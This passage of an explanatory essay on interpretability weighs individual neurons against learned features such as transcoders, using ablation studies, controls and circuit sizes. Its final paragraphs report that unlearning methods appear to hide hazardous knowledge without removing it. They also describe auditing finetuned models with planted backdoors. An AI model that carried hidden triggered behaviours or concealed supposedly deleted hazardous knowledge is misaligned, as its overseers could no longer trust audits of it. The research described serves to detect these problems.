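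With all the neurons on, García Márquez gets 95% of the probability among these four. His share falls to 72% if a researcher switches off half of the last group, and to 26% if the whole group is off, while Borges gets 70%. As in Shone and Dunlap's case, the probability falls gradually and the model ends up with an answer closely related to the right one.

Shone and Dunlap suggest that some hallucinations arise this way, when a model lacks a fact and gives a plausible answer instead. In the table, this would happen if the novel were so obscure that training never built up the last row. The other rows would still produce a name, and nothing in the arithmetic would show that it was a guess.

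The same table shows that a neuron can be related to a fact without supporting it. If the researcher switches off only the neurons for Latin American literature, the figure for García Márquez rises from 95% to 96%, because those neurons favour Borges. Someone who read their labels would naturally have listed them among the neurons that hold the fact.

If the model uses clues and not a code, its wrong answers should get less specific as more clues are removed. Turning off the last two groups leaves Cervantes tied with the two Latin Americans, and turning off the Spanish group as well adds Tolstoy to the tie. A single wrong answer that is closely related to the right one could be luck, so a much stronger test would be to count how many wrong answers are closely related to the right ones across many facts.

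The first token of the answer is also an imperfect measure of the fact. If the answer starts with "Gabriel", a neuron that promotes "Gabriel" in all sorts of contexts, as the "John" neuron does with "John", will count as part of the fact.

### When later layers make up the loss

A fact may survive an ablation even if the model does not store it in several places. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) switched off one attention layer at a time while a language model recalled facts, and found that another layer often compensated for part of the effect. They also found late MLP layers that normally lower the leading token's score but lowered it less after an ablation. Both effects appeared in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and would be expected to encourage backups.

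Researchers can tell compensation from wide storage by running the ablation twice, once with the later layers free to respond and once with those layers held at the outputs they gave before the ablation. The next table compares three imaginary models in which the researcher switches off a group of neurons that adds 4 to the right answer's score.

| The rest of the model | Score before | Score after, later layers free | Score after, later layers held |
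| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other neurons always add 6 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| The same, but a later layer adds 3 if the group is off | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Other neurons add 16, and a late layer subtracts half the total | 10 | 8 | 6 |

The last column shows that the group contributes equally in all three models. But when the later layers are left free, removing the group seems to cause a loss of 4, 1 or 2, depending on the model. In the bottom row, the loss looks small even though there is no backup, because the late layer has less to subtract.

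Compensation therefore inflates the number of neurons that a researcher has to change. If later layers restore half of every loss, the researcher has to remove about twice as much to get the same drop, so a count like 44 to 273 partly reflects compensation. Compensation can also change which neurons are selected. If a researcher picks each new neuron by its effect in an already damaged model, some may be backups that did not contribute to the answer while the model was intact.

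This makes a failed ablation weaker evidence for the objection's claim that the fact is spread across many neurons. But it doesn't help the reply much, because labels for backup neurons would describe the damaged model, not how the model normally recalls the fact.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the Hydra effect as a case of overdetermination, in which several pathways would each be enough to produce the same behaviour. A fact may therefore have no unique set of neurons. Suppose 100 neurons each add 0.1 to the right answer's score, for a total of 10, and the runner-up scores 5. Switching off any 51 of them lowers the right answer's score to 4.9, so the model gets the fact wrong. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose those 51, so two equally careful researchers could report different sets, each of which is enough to break the fact.

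### Would any neurons have looked related?

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. With thousands of spots to test, some will match by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this.

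The paper does the same with a BERT model whose weights are random, and which therefore cannot have learned anything about language. When the model was given 300 sentences from film reviews, several components of its activity correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this with some success. A standard statistical correction removes such correlations. According to the paper, the harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those the same method finds in a random network. For instance, sparse autoencoders find features that look interpretable in random transformers too.

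The worry applies to labels for fact neurons, because almost anything can seem related to a famous novel, not only "Colombia" but also "rain", "family", "Nobel" and "hundred". If a judge would accept 20% of all neurons as related, about 55 of 273 would pass even if they had nothing to do with the fact. The claim that the neurons are "generally related" to the fact therefore requires a share well above that 20%.

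The way the neurons are selected makes the problem worse. Suppose a researcher picks neurons because switching them off lowers the probability of "García", then reads their output vectors with the J-lens. Because these neurons were chosen, roughly, for raising "García" on this prompt, their lists will tend to include "García" or similar names. The agreement between the two methods is therefore partly built in, though it isn't guaranteed, since the J-lens averages over many texts and the ablation uses one.

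A rough calculation shows how high selection alone can place "García" in a vector's token list. Suppose the output vectors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were random, and the directions for different tokens were unrelated and equally long. If all 458,752 vectors were ranked by how much they raise "García", the 44th would be in the top 0.01%. By symmetry, only about 0.01% of the other tokens would score higher on that vector than "García" does. That is about 12 of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary, so "García" would be about 13th in the vector's list. It would usually be first or second in the lists for the first few vectors, and about 77th in the list for the 273rd.

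So a few neurons with the right name at the top would prove very little. Random vectors would be unlikely to produce a long list in which nearly every neuron has clearly related tokens at the top, provided the judge's standard for "related" was strict.

Several controls would help to rule out a story told after the fact:

- Compare the chosen neurons with others in the same layers that fire just as strongly on the prompt but have no effect on the answer. A question about a novel will activate plenty of neurons to do with books, whether or not the model uses them to find the author.
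- Mix up the facts. Give a judge the labels of one fact's neurons and all 18 facts, and ask which fact they belong to. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time.
- Repeat the analysis on a model with some layers reset to random weights, or with the residual stream rotated at random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends both, and notes that 20 random versions are already enough to reach the usual 5% level of significance.
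- Make the labels predict something new. Tigges and colleagues had a model simulate a neuron's strong activations from its description alone, and the simulated values repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, measured against the most that could be repaired.

The comparison with equally active neurons matters most for Shone and Dunlap's claim. Their interventions are good evidence that the chosen neurons affect the answer, because intervening on irrelevant neurons would not lower the answer's probability. But the interventions don't test whether the neurons' labels are correct, because intervening on the same 273 neurons would have the same effect if every label were wrong.

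### Reading, editing and removing a fact

The finding helps most with reading neurons, at least when a researcher already knows the fact and wants to see how the model reaches it. If the model names Borges, the labels of the active neurons may show that the model represented the right continent and profession but nothing specific to the novel. This diagnosis is useful, and a list of weights would not provide it.

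Even so, someone can read 273 labels one at a time and still be unable to predict the model's answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which people could mentally simulate only models with a handful of interacting parts. Shone and Dunlap group the neurons into a few paths, which seems like the right remedy, but each group needs its own test because a label can fit most of the neurons in a group but not the one that matters for the answer.

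Discovering an unknown fact is harder than explaining a known one. The labels "Latin America", "novelist" and "Colombia" fit thousands of true and false statements. The model links García Márquez to this particular book through the connection between the title and those neurons, which Nanda and colleagues could not read. Shone and Dunlap's reply is therefore stronger on what neurons contribute to an answer than on how the model finds the right contributions.

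Editing a fact means replacing the answer with a chosen one and leaving other facts alone. Switching neurons off doesn't do this. It produced Borges because Borges was the next most likely answer, and a researcher who wanted Tolstoy would have had to add something. Neurons for Latin American literature presumably also serve hundreds of other facts, so changing them could damage those too.

Facts can be edited without interpreting individual neurons. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, changed single facts by adjusting the whole down projection of one MLP layer, which alters many neurons slightly and requires no neuron labels. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) then found, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, that the layers where a fact seemed to be located were not reliably the best ones to edit. Knowing which neurons recall a fact may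 therefore help little in choosing where to edit it, but it could help more in checking what else the edit has affected.

A wrong answer to one question doesn't show that a model has lost a fact. The model might still name the right author if someone rewords the question, offers four names to choose from or asks what García Márquez wrote. It might also relearn the fact quickly. 新智元 describes a test by Deeb and Roger (2024) of models that had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to delete knowledge. They retrained the models on some of the supposedly deleted facts, then asked about other deleted facts that couldn't be inferred from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

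Distribution makes this problem worse even if every neuron is readable. A researcher who switches off the 44 most important neurons for a fact may leave a hundred weaker ones that still make the right answer more likely, but not enough to rank it first. A little retraining could strengthen them. To show that the fact is gone, the researcher would have to retrain the edited model on who wrote other novels and find that it still does not answer "García Márquez".

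## Neurons or learned features as the unit of explanation

If all three replies succeed, neurons are easier to interpret than most researchers thought, but learned features could still be the better unit of explanation. Going back to neurons makes sense only if few enough neurons matter at a time for a person to examine them, and they explain the model at least as well as learned features do. Most of the evidence on these two conditions comes from groups other than Shone and Dunlap's.

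### How many neurons control one behaviour

Arora and colleagues counted the neurons in circuits. For them, a circuit is a small set of units that can produce a behaviour while every unit outside it stays fixed at its average activation. Their main task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should score "are" above "is", and after "The parent" it should do the reverse. Harder sentences put another noun in the way, as in "The secretaries near the cars". If m is the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the incorrect one, then

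faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the whole model − m with nothing)

where "nothing" means that all the units stay at their averages. A companion measure, completeness, has the same form but starts from m for the model without the circuit. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. For example, suppose m is 5 for the whole model, 0.2 for nothing, 4.7 for the circuit alone and 0.5 for everything except the circuit. Faithfulness is then 4.5/4.8 = 0.94, and completeness is 0.3/4.8 = 0.06.

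Roughly 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features were no sparser.

Neurons had performed worse in earlier comparisons of this kind, and Arora and colleagues changed two things. First, they represented neurons by the activations a, before the down projection, rather than by the entries of the MLP's output vector, as previous work had. This matters because one active neuron changes every entry of the output. Suppose a neuron with w = (0.5, −0.3, 0.8, 0.1) has an activation of 2 and all the others have an activation of zero. The activations then contain one non-zero number, but the output, (1.0, −0.6, 1.6, 0.2), contains four. In Llama it would contain 4,096, and when many neurons are active, each entry combines contributions from all of them.

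The axes of the output are also arbitrary. One could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the weights to match and get a model that behaves identically. The activations can't be rotated this way, because the gate and the multiplication act on each neuron separately. Arora and colleagues suspect this is why the activations are the better basis. Using them made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

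They also changed how they chose the neurons. Ablating hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time would take too many runs, so researchers estimate each neuron's effect from gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each activation. The usual method, integrated gradients, took ten backward passes through the model in these experiments and is noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which takes one pass. RelP freezes parts of the model at their values on the current text, so that the rest is linear. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities. If an activation of 6 is the product of 3 and 2, then multiplying each factor by its gradient credits both factors with 6, for a total of 12. Halving credits each with 3, which gives the correct total of 6. With RelP, neurons caught up with sparse autoencoders trained on the same MLPs.

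Part of the case against neurons therefore applied only to how researchers had measured them. But subject-verb agreement is a narrow test. Anything that raises "is" and "are" equally cancels out of m, so the 200 neurons don't necessarily include the ones that lead the model to predict a verb.

A question with more content needs a longer explanation. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, 257 neurons passed the threshold for importance. Arora and colleagues chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. In a set of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 could switch most of the answers from the capital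 to the state.

These interventions are good evidence about the 23 neurons. The other 234 also affected the answer, and their descriptions were presumably less helpful. Arora and colleagues list as a limitation that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### How many neurons a whole prediction needs

Tigges and colleagues' ablation tested all of a model's predictions at once. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the loss by 2.9%. Their model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons per layer, and Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 most active. If the loss started at 2, the probability of the correct next token fell by about 6% on average, a small but real drop.

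The model relies on strong activations, which helps the case for neurons because Tigges and colleagues also found that they could describe stronger activations more precisely.

One model can't show a trend, so the table gives inneratom-ai's counts for the four dense families among the 23 open models, with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss.

| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
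| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed still fell with model size in every family, because the total number of neurons grew faster than the number needed. In Gemma 3, the total grew 36-fold from the smallest model to the largest, and each doubling of the total multiplied the number needed by about 1.8.

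Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse under a different count. When inneratom-ai included the always-active expert that Goodfire had left untouched and ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of those neurons to stay within the same limit, compared with Goodfire's 7.8%.

The share is the relevant figure for judging whether weak activations matter, but the number of neurons is more important to someone trying to read an explanation, and it is discouragingly large. Labeling each of 286,000 neurons in ten words would take nearly three million words for a single token.

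Arora and colleagues' circuits show that a few hundred neurons can be enough to answer a narrow question. The premise that few neurons matter at a time therefore holds for particular behaviours. It does not hold for a complete account of what a large model does on one token, and it becomes less accurate as models grow.

### How well descriptions fit neurons

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. A judge model given only a description was 95% accurate, measured against random text, at predicting whether the neuron would fire in a passage.

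It is easy to tell a neuron's passages from random text. A description of a Colorado neuron that said only "American places" would still separate most of its passages from random ones. A judge with high accuracy can also raise many false alarms. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is right 95% of the time, whether or not the neuron fires. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires and wrongly flag 4,995 of the others, so fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct.

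In the simulation test, predicted activations repaired 73% of the damage from an ablation. This test is harder to pass with a vague description, because the predictions have to get the strength roughly right at each token to repair the model's output. But the 73% result covers only strong activations.

Tigges and colleagues also traced which components drive each neuron and which use its output, and they sorted each neuron's activations into "modes" according to these connections. Most neurons had a single mode, or had one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Some had several, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

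Cammarata gives the best-known figures in this debate. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative. If 10% of poles lack a single main job, then between 10% and 20% of neurons have at least one such pole, depending on how often both poles of the same neuron lack one.

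The estimate also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. Cammarata's Titanic neuron responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and one could count these responses as extensions of one function or as additional functions. Cammarata doesn't put much weight on a single score, and included one because early readers of the essay felt lost without it.

These figures are easy to confuse with Shone and Dunlap's 1%, but they measure different things.

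| Source | What it counts | What counts against neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cammarata | Neuron poles | A pole has several jobs, or none that anyone can identify |
| Tigges and colleagues, detection | Passages | The description doesn't predict whether the neuron fires |
| Tigges and colleagues, simulation | Damage from an ablation | Predicted activations don't repair the model |
| Shone and Dunlap | Sampled cases | A neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once |

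The "John" neuron would pass Shone and Dunlap's test because it adds the same name each time. It could also pass the detection test with a description that mentions both password crackers and the Gospels. But if different components drive it in those two contexts, Tigges and colleagues' method might give it two modes. Cammarata's figure of 10% for poles without a single job is consistent with the 1% figure for mixed outputs, because a pole can do two jobs at different times while writing the same readable vector.

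In mixture-of-experts models, the router may partly explain why neurons look clean. inneratom-ai found that expert neurons look unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router sends them. In two models, the neurons looked almost as selective when the same tokens were grouped by an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router, so much of their selectivity there comes from grouping the tokens.

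A defender of neurons could reply that an expert's neurons never run on the other tokens, so their behaviour there is irrelevant. That seems right, but then the explanation has to include the router as well as a list of neuron labels. inneratom-ai has not repeated the check on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on what the token is.

### What transcoders find

A more direct way to choose between neurons and learned features is to train features on a model and see what they turn out to be. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) did this with 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

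A transcoder feature has one vector that detects its input and one that it writes, whereas a gated neuron detects its input with two vectors, g and u. When the gate is wide open, SiLU(g·x) is close to g·x, and the activation is approximately

a ≈ (g·x)(u·x) = ¼[((g + u)·x)² − ((g − u)·x)²]

A strong positive activation means that x points along g + u, and a strong negative one means that x points along g − u. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two features, one that writes w and one that writes −w.

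They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if both its vectors are close to those of the same neuron, usually with cosines above 0.6 or 0.7. Such matches are much closer than chance would produce, since in a space of 4,096 dimensions the best match for a random vector among 28,672 others would have a cosine of about 0.06.

Neuron features make up a small part of most of these dictionaries, but they fire more than ten times as often as the other features. Early layers have few of them. In late layers, they account for about half of all active features across the transcoders, and in the Gemma family their share rises from 58% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 83% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Researchers using transcoders to explain an answer most often look at features near the output, and many of those features are effectively individual neurons.

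The match extends to what the features do. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found neuron features for these neurons in public transcoders, and removing those features' contributions reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

The remaining features are harder to interpret as facts about the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values and looked for features that appeared in both. With about 32,000 features per dictionary, 9,800 appeared in both, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, about 30 times as many, only 22,000 did. That is close to the 20,480 features the layer's neurons would provide, counting each neuron's positive and negative signs separately.

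About half of those 22,000 stable features were not neuron features, however, so transcoders do find some stable structure that no single neuron matches. These features are rarely active. Stable features account for 13.7% of activations in the million-feature dictionary, and those that are also neuron features account for 10.5%, which leaves 3.2% for the rest.

Instability doesn't prove that the other features are meaningless, because there could be several equally good ways to divide up the same activity. Shabalin and Piotrowski found stronger evidence by comparing the transcoders with the MLPs themselves. They computed how the output of each MLP responds to small changes in its input and compared this with the transcoder's response. In one late layer, the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.3. It was just as high with the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 with all the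 other features together.

Some of this may reflect how people train transcoders. In one of the two training setups, the other features stayed close to their random starting directions. When Shabalin and Piotrowski instead started the features along neuron directions, the proportion whose detecting vector resembled a neuron's (a cosine above 0.5) rose from 11% to 92%, and reconstruction was no worse. The number of neuron features in a dictionary therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of starting directions.

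### Where neurons lose

Transcoders still find concepts that neurons miss. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the passage on which each fired most strongly. The feature fired on the phrase in 75.6% of cases and the neuron in almost none. In a newer mixture-of-experts model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, the figure for neurons was 20.1%, perhaps because such models have many more neurons. Even so, a transcoder will probably be better at finding something as specific as a phrase.

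The same problem appears when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". The model activates three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 and none that is specific to red. The transcoder's features each combine two to four neurons, and some of these features respond only to red. If, for example, one neuron fired on red things and wine, and another on red things and traffic signs, a reader could not tell from either label alone that the text is about red, but could tell from the two together. Researchers turned from neurons to learned features to look for combinations like this.

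Shabalin and Piotrowski say they are uncertain whether the model itself uses such combinations. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues on theoretical grounds that a model would compress its concepts through superposition in the residual stream rather than in its MLP neurons, because the need for compression is much greater there. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 458,752 neurons write to a stream of 4,096 entries, or 112 neurons for every entry. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons as well would add too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. If this is right, the neurons for "red" represent broad categories that overlap, and the overlap is still informative to anyone who reads both.

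Shabalin and Piotrowski's other comparisons are mixed. On 113 classification tasks, the strongest neuron activations matched or beat transcoders in all eight comparisons. Neurons also scored about as well as transcoders on an automated test of whether the passages that activate a unit most strongly have something in common, but they did noticeably worse when the test drew on the full range of activations. This pattern agrees with Goodfire's results, which also concern strong activations.

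When only the strongest neuron activations were kept, the model's predictions were also worse than when a transcoder replaced the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a single matrix to correct the output, and the predictions became better than with a transcoder, although the neurons still reproduced the MLP's output vector less accurately. This is possible because some errors in that vector lie along directions that later layers ignore. But the correction requires some training, so it gives up part of the advantage of using neurons that are already in the model.

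The least favourable result for neurons comes from AlexNet, an early image classifier. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which activity varies most, and reports that the neurons gave less complete explanations that were also harder to understand. AlexNet's older architecture may be a reason, since the late layers of Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 became legible only with newer architectural features, but nobody seems to have tried retraining AlexNet with such features.

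Together, these comparisons support starting with neurons in the later layers of a language model and turning to a transcoder when the neurons' labels are too coarse. Shabalin and Piotrowski give similar advice. They recommend against transcoders with fewer than four features per neuron, which in practice rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models.

### Whether the results depend on the text

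Cammarata's essay drew strong objections before Goodfire had published its technical results. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that the field understands less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

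Potts's complaint is weaker now that Tigges and colleagues have published measurements. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because researchers could know the main job of most neurons without knowing how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer together. Cammarata concedes that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

testingthewaters makes a more specific criticism, which applies to the measurements as well. Every description, mode and accuracy score comes from some collection of text, and neurons may look tidy only on text of that kind. testingthewaters would like to see the same tests on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, on gibberish, on "glitch tokens" that make models behave strangely, on system prompts and on jailbreaks. An explanation should also predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the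 prompt does, which is a demanding standard on ordinary text.

One of Goodfire's results partly answers testingthewaters's worry about unknown triggers. Using only the descriptions, a model could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions hold for at least some text outside the sample. But this doesn't rule out other triggers that the descriptions miss.

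Even a large corpus can miss rare triggers. If a trigger never appears in 10 billion tokens, one can be 95% confident that it occurs fewer than three times per 10 billion tokens in text of the same kind. That still allows up to 300 occurrences in a trillion tokens of use. The calculation also doesn't apply to text that is unusual on purpose, such as jailbreaks.

Learned features have the same weakness, arguably to a greater degree. A researcher needs a collection of text to describe either a neuron or a feature, but also needs text to train the dictionary that defines the feature. A neuron's vectors stay the same whatever text the researcher chooses. The criticism is therefore a reason to distrust labels that come from one dataset, but only a weak reason to prefer transcoders.

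### Uses that don't need a complete explanation

A partial explanation is enough for many practical purposes. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining models' mechanisms and towards work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months.

In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on tasks of this sort in open-weight models, using a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose the neurons. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but their output vectors steered the models about as well as trained methods did. Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron before and after finetuning in models with deliberately planted problems, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.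 The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and finetuning appeared to reuse functions that the neurons already had. Neurons also helped show how unlearning methods hide hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, in some cases apparently in a way that resembles a backdoor.
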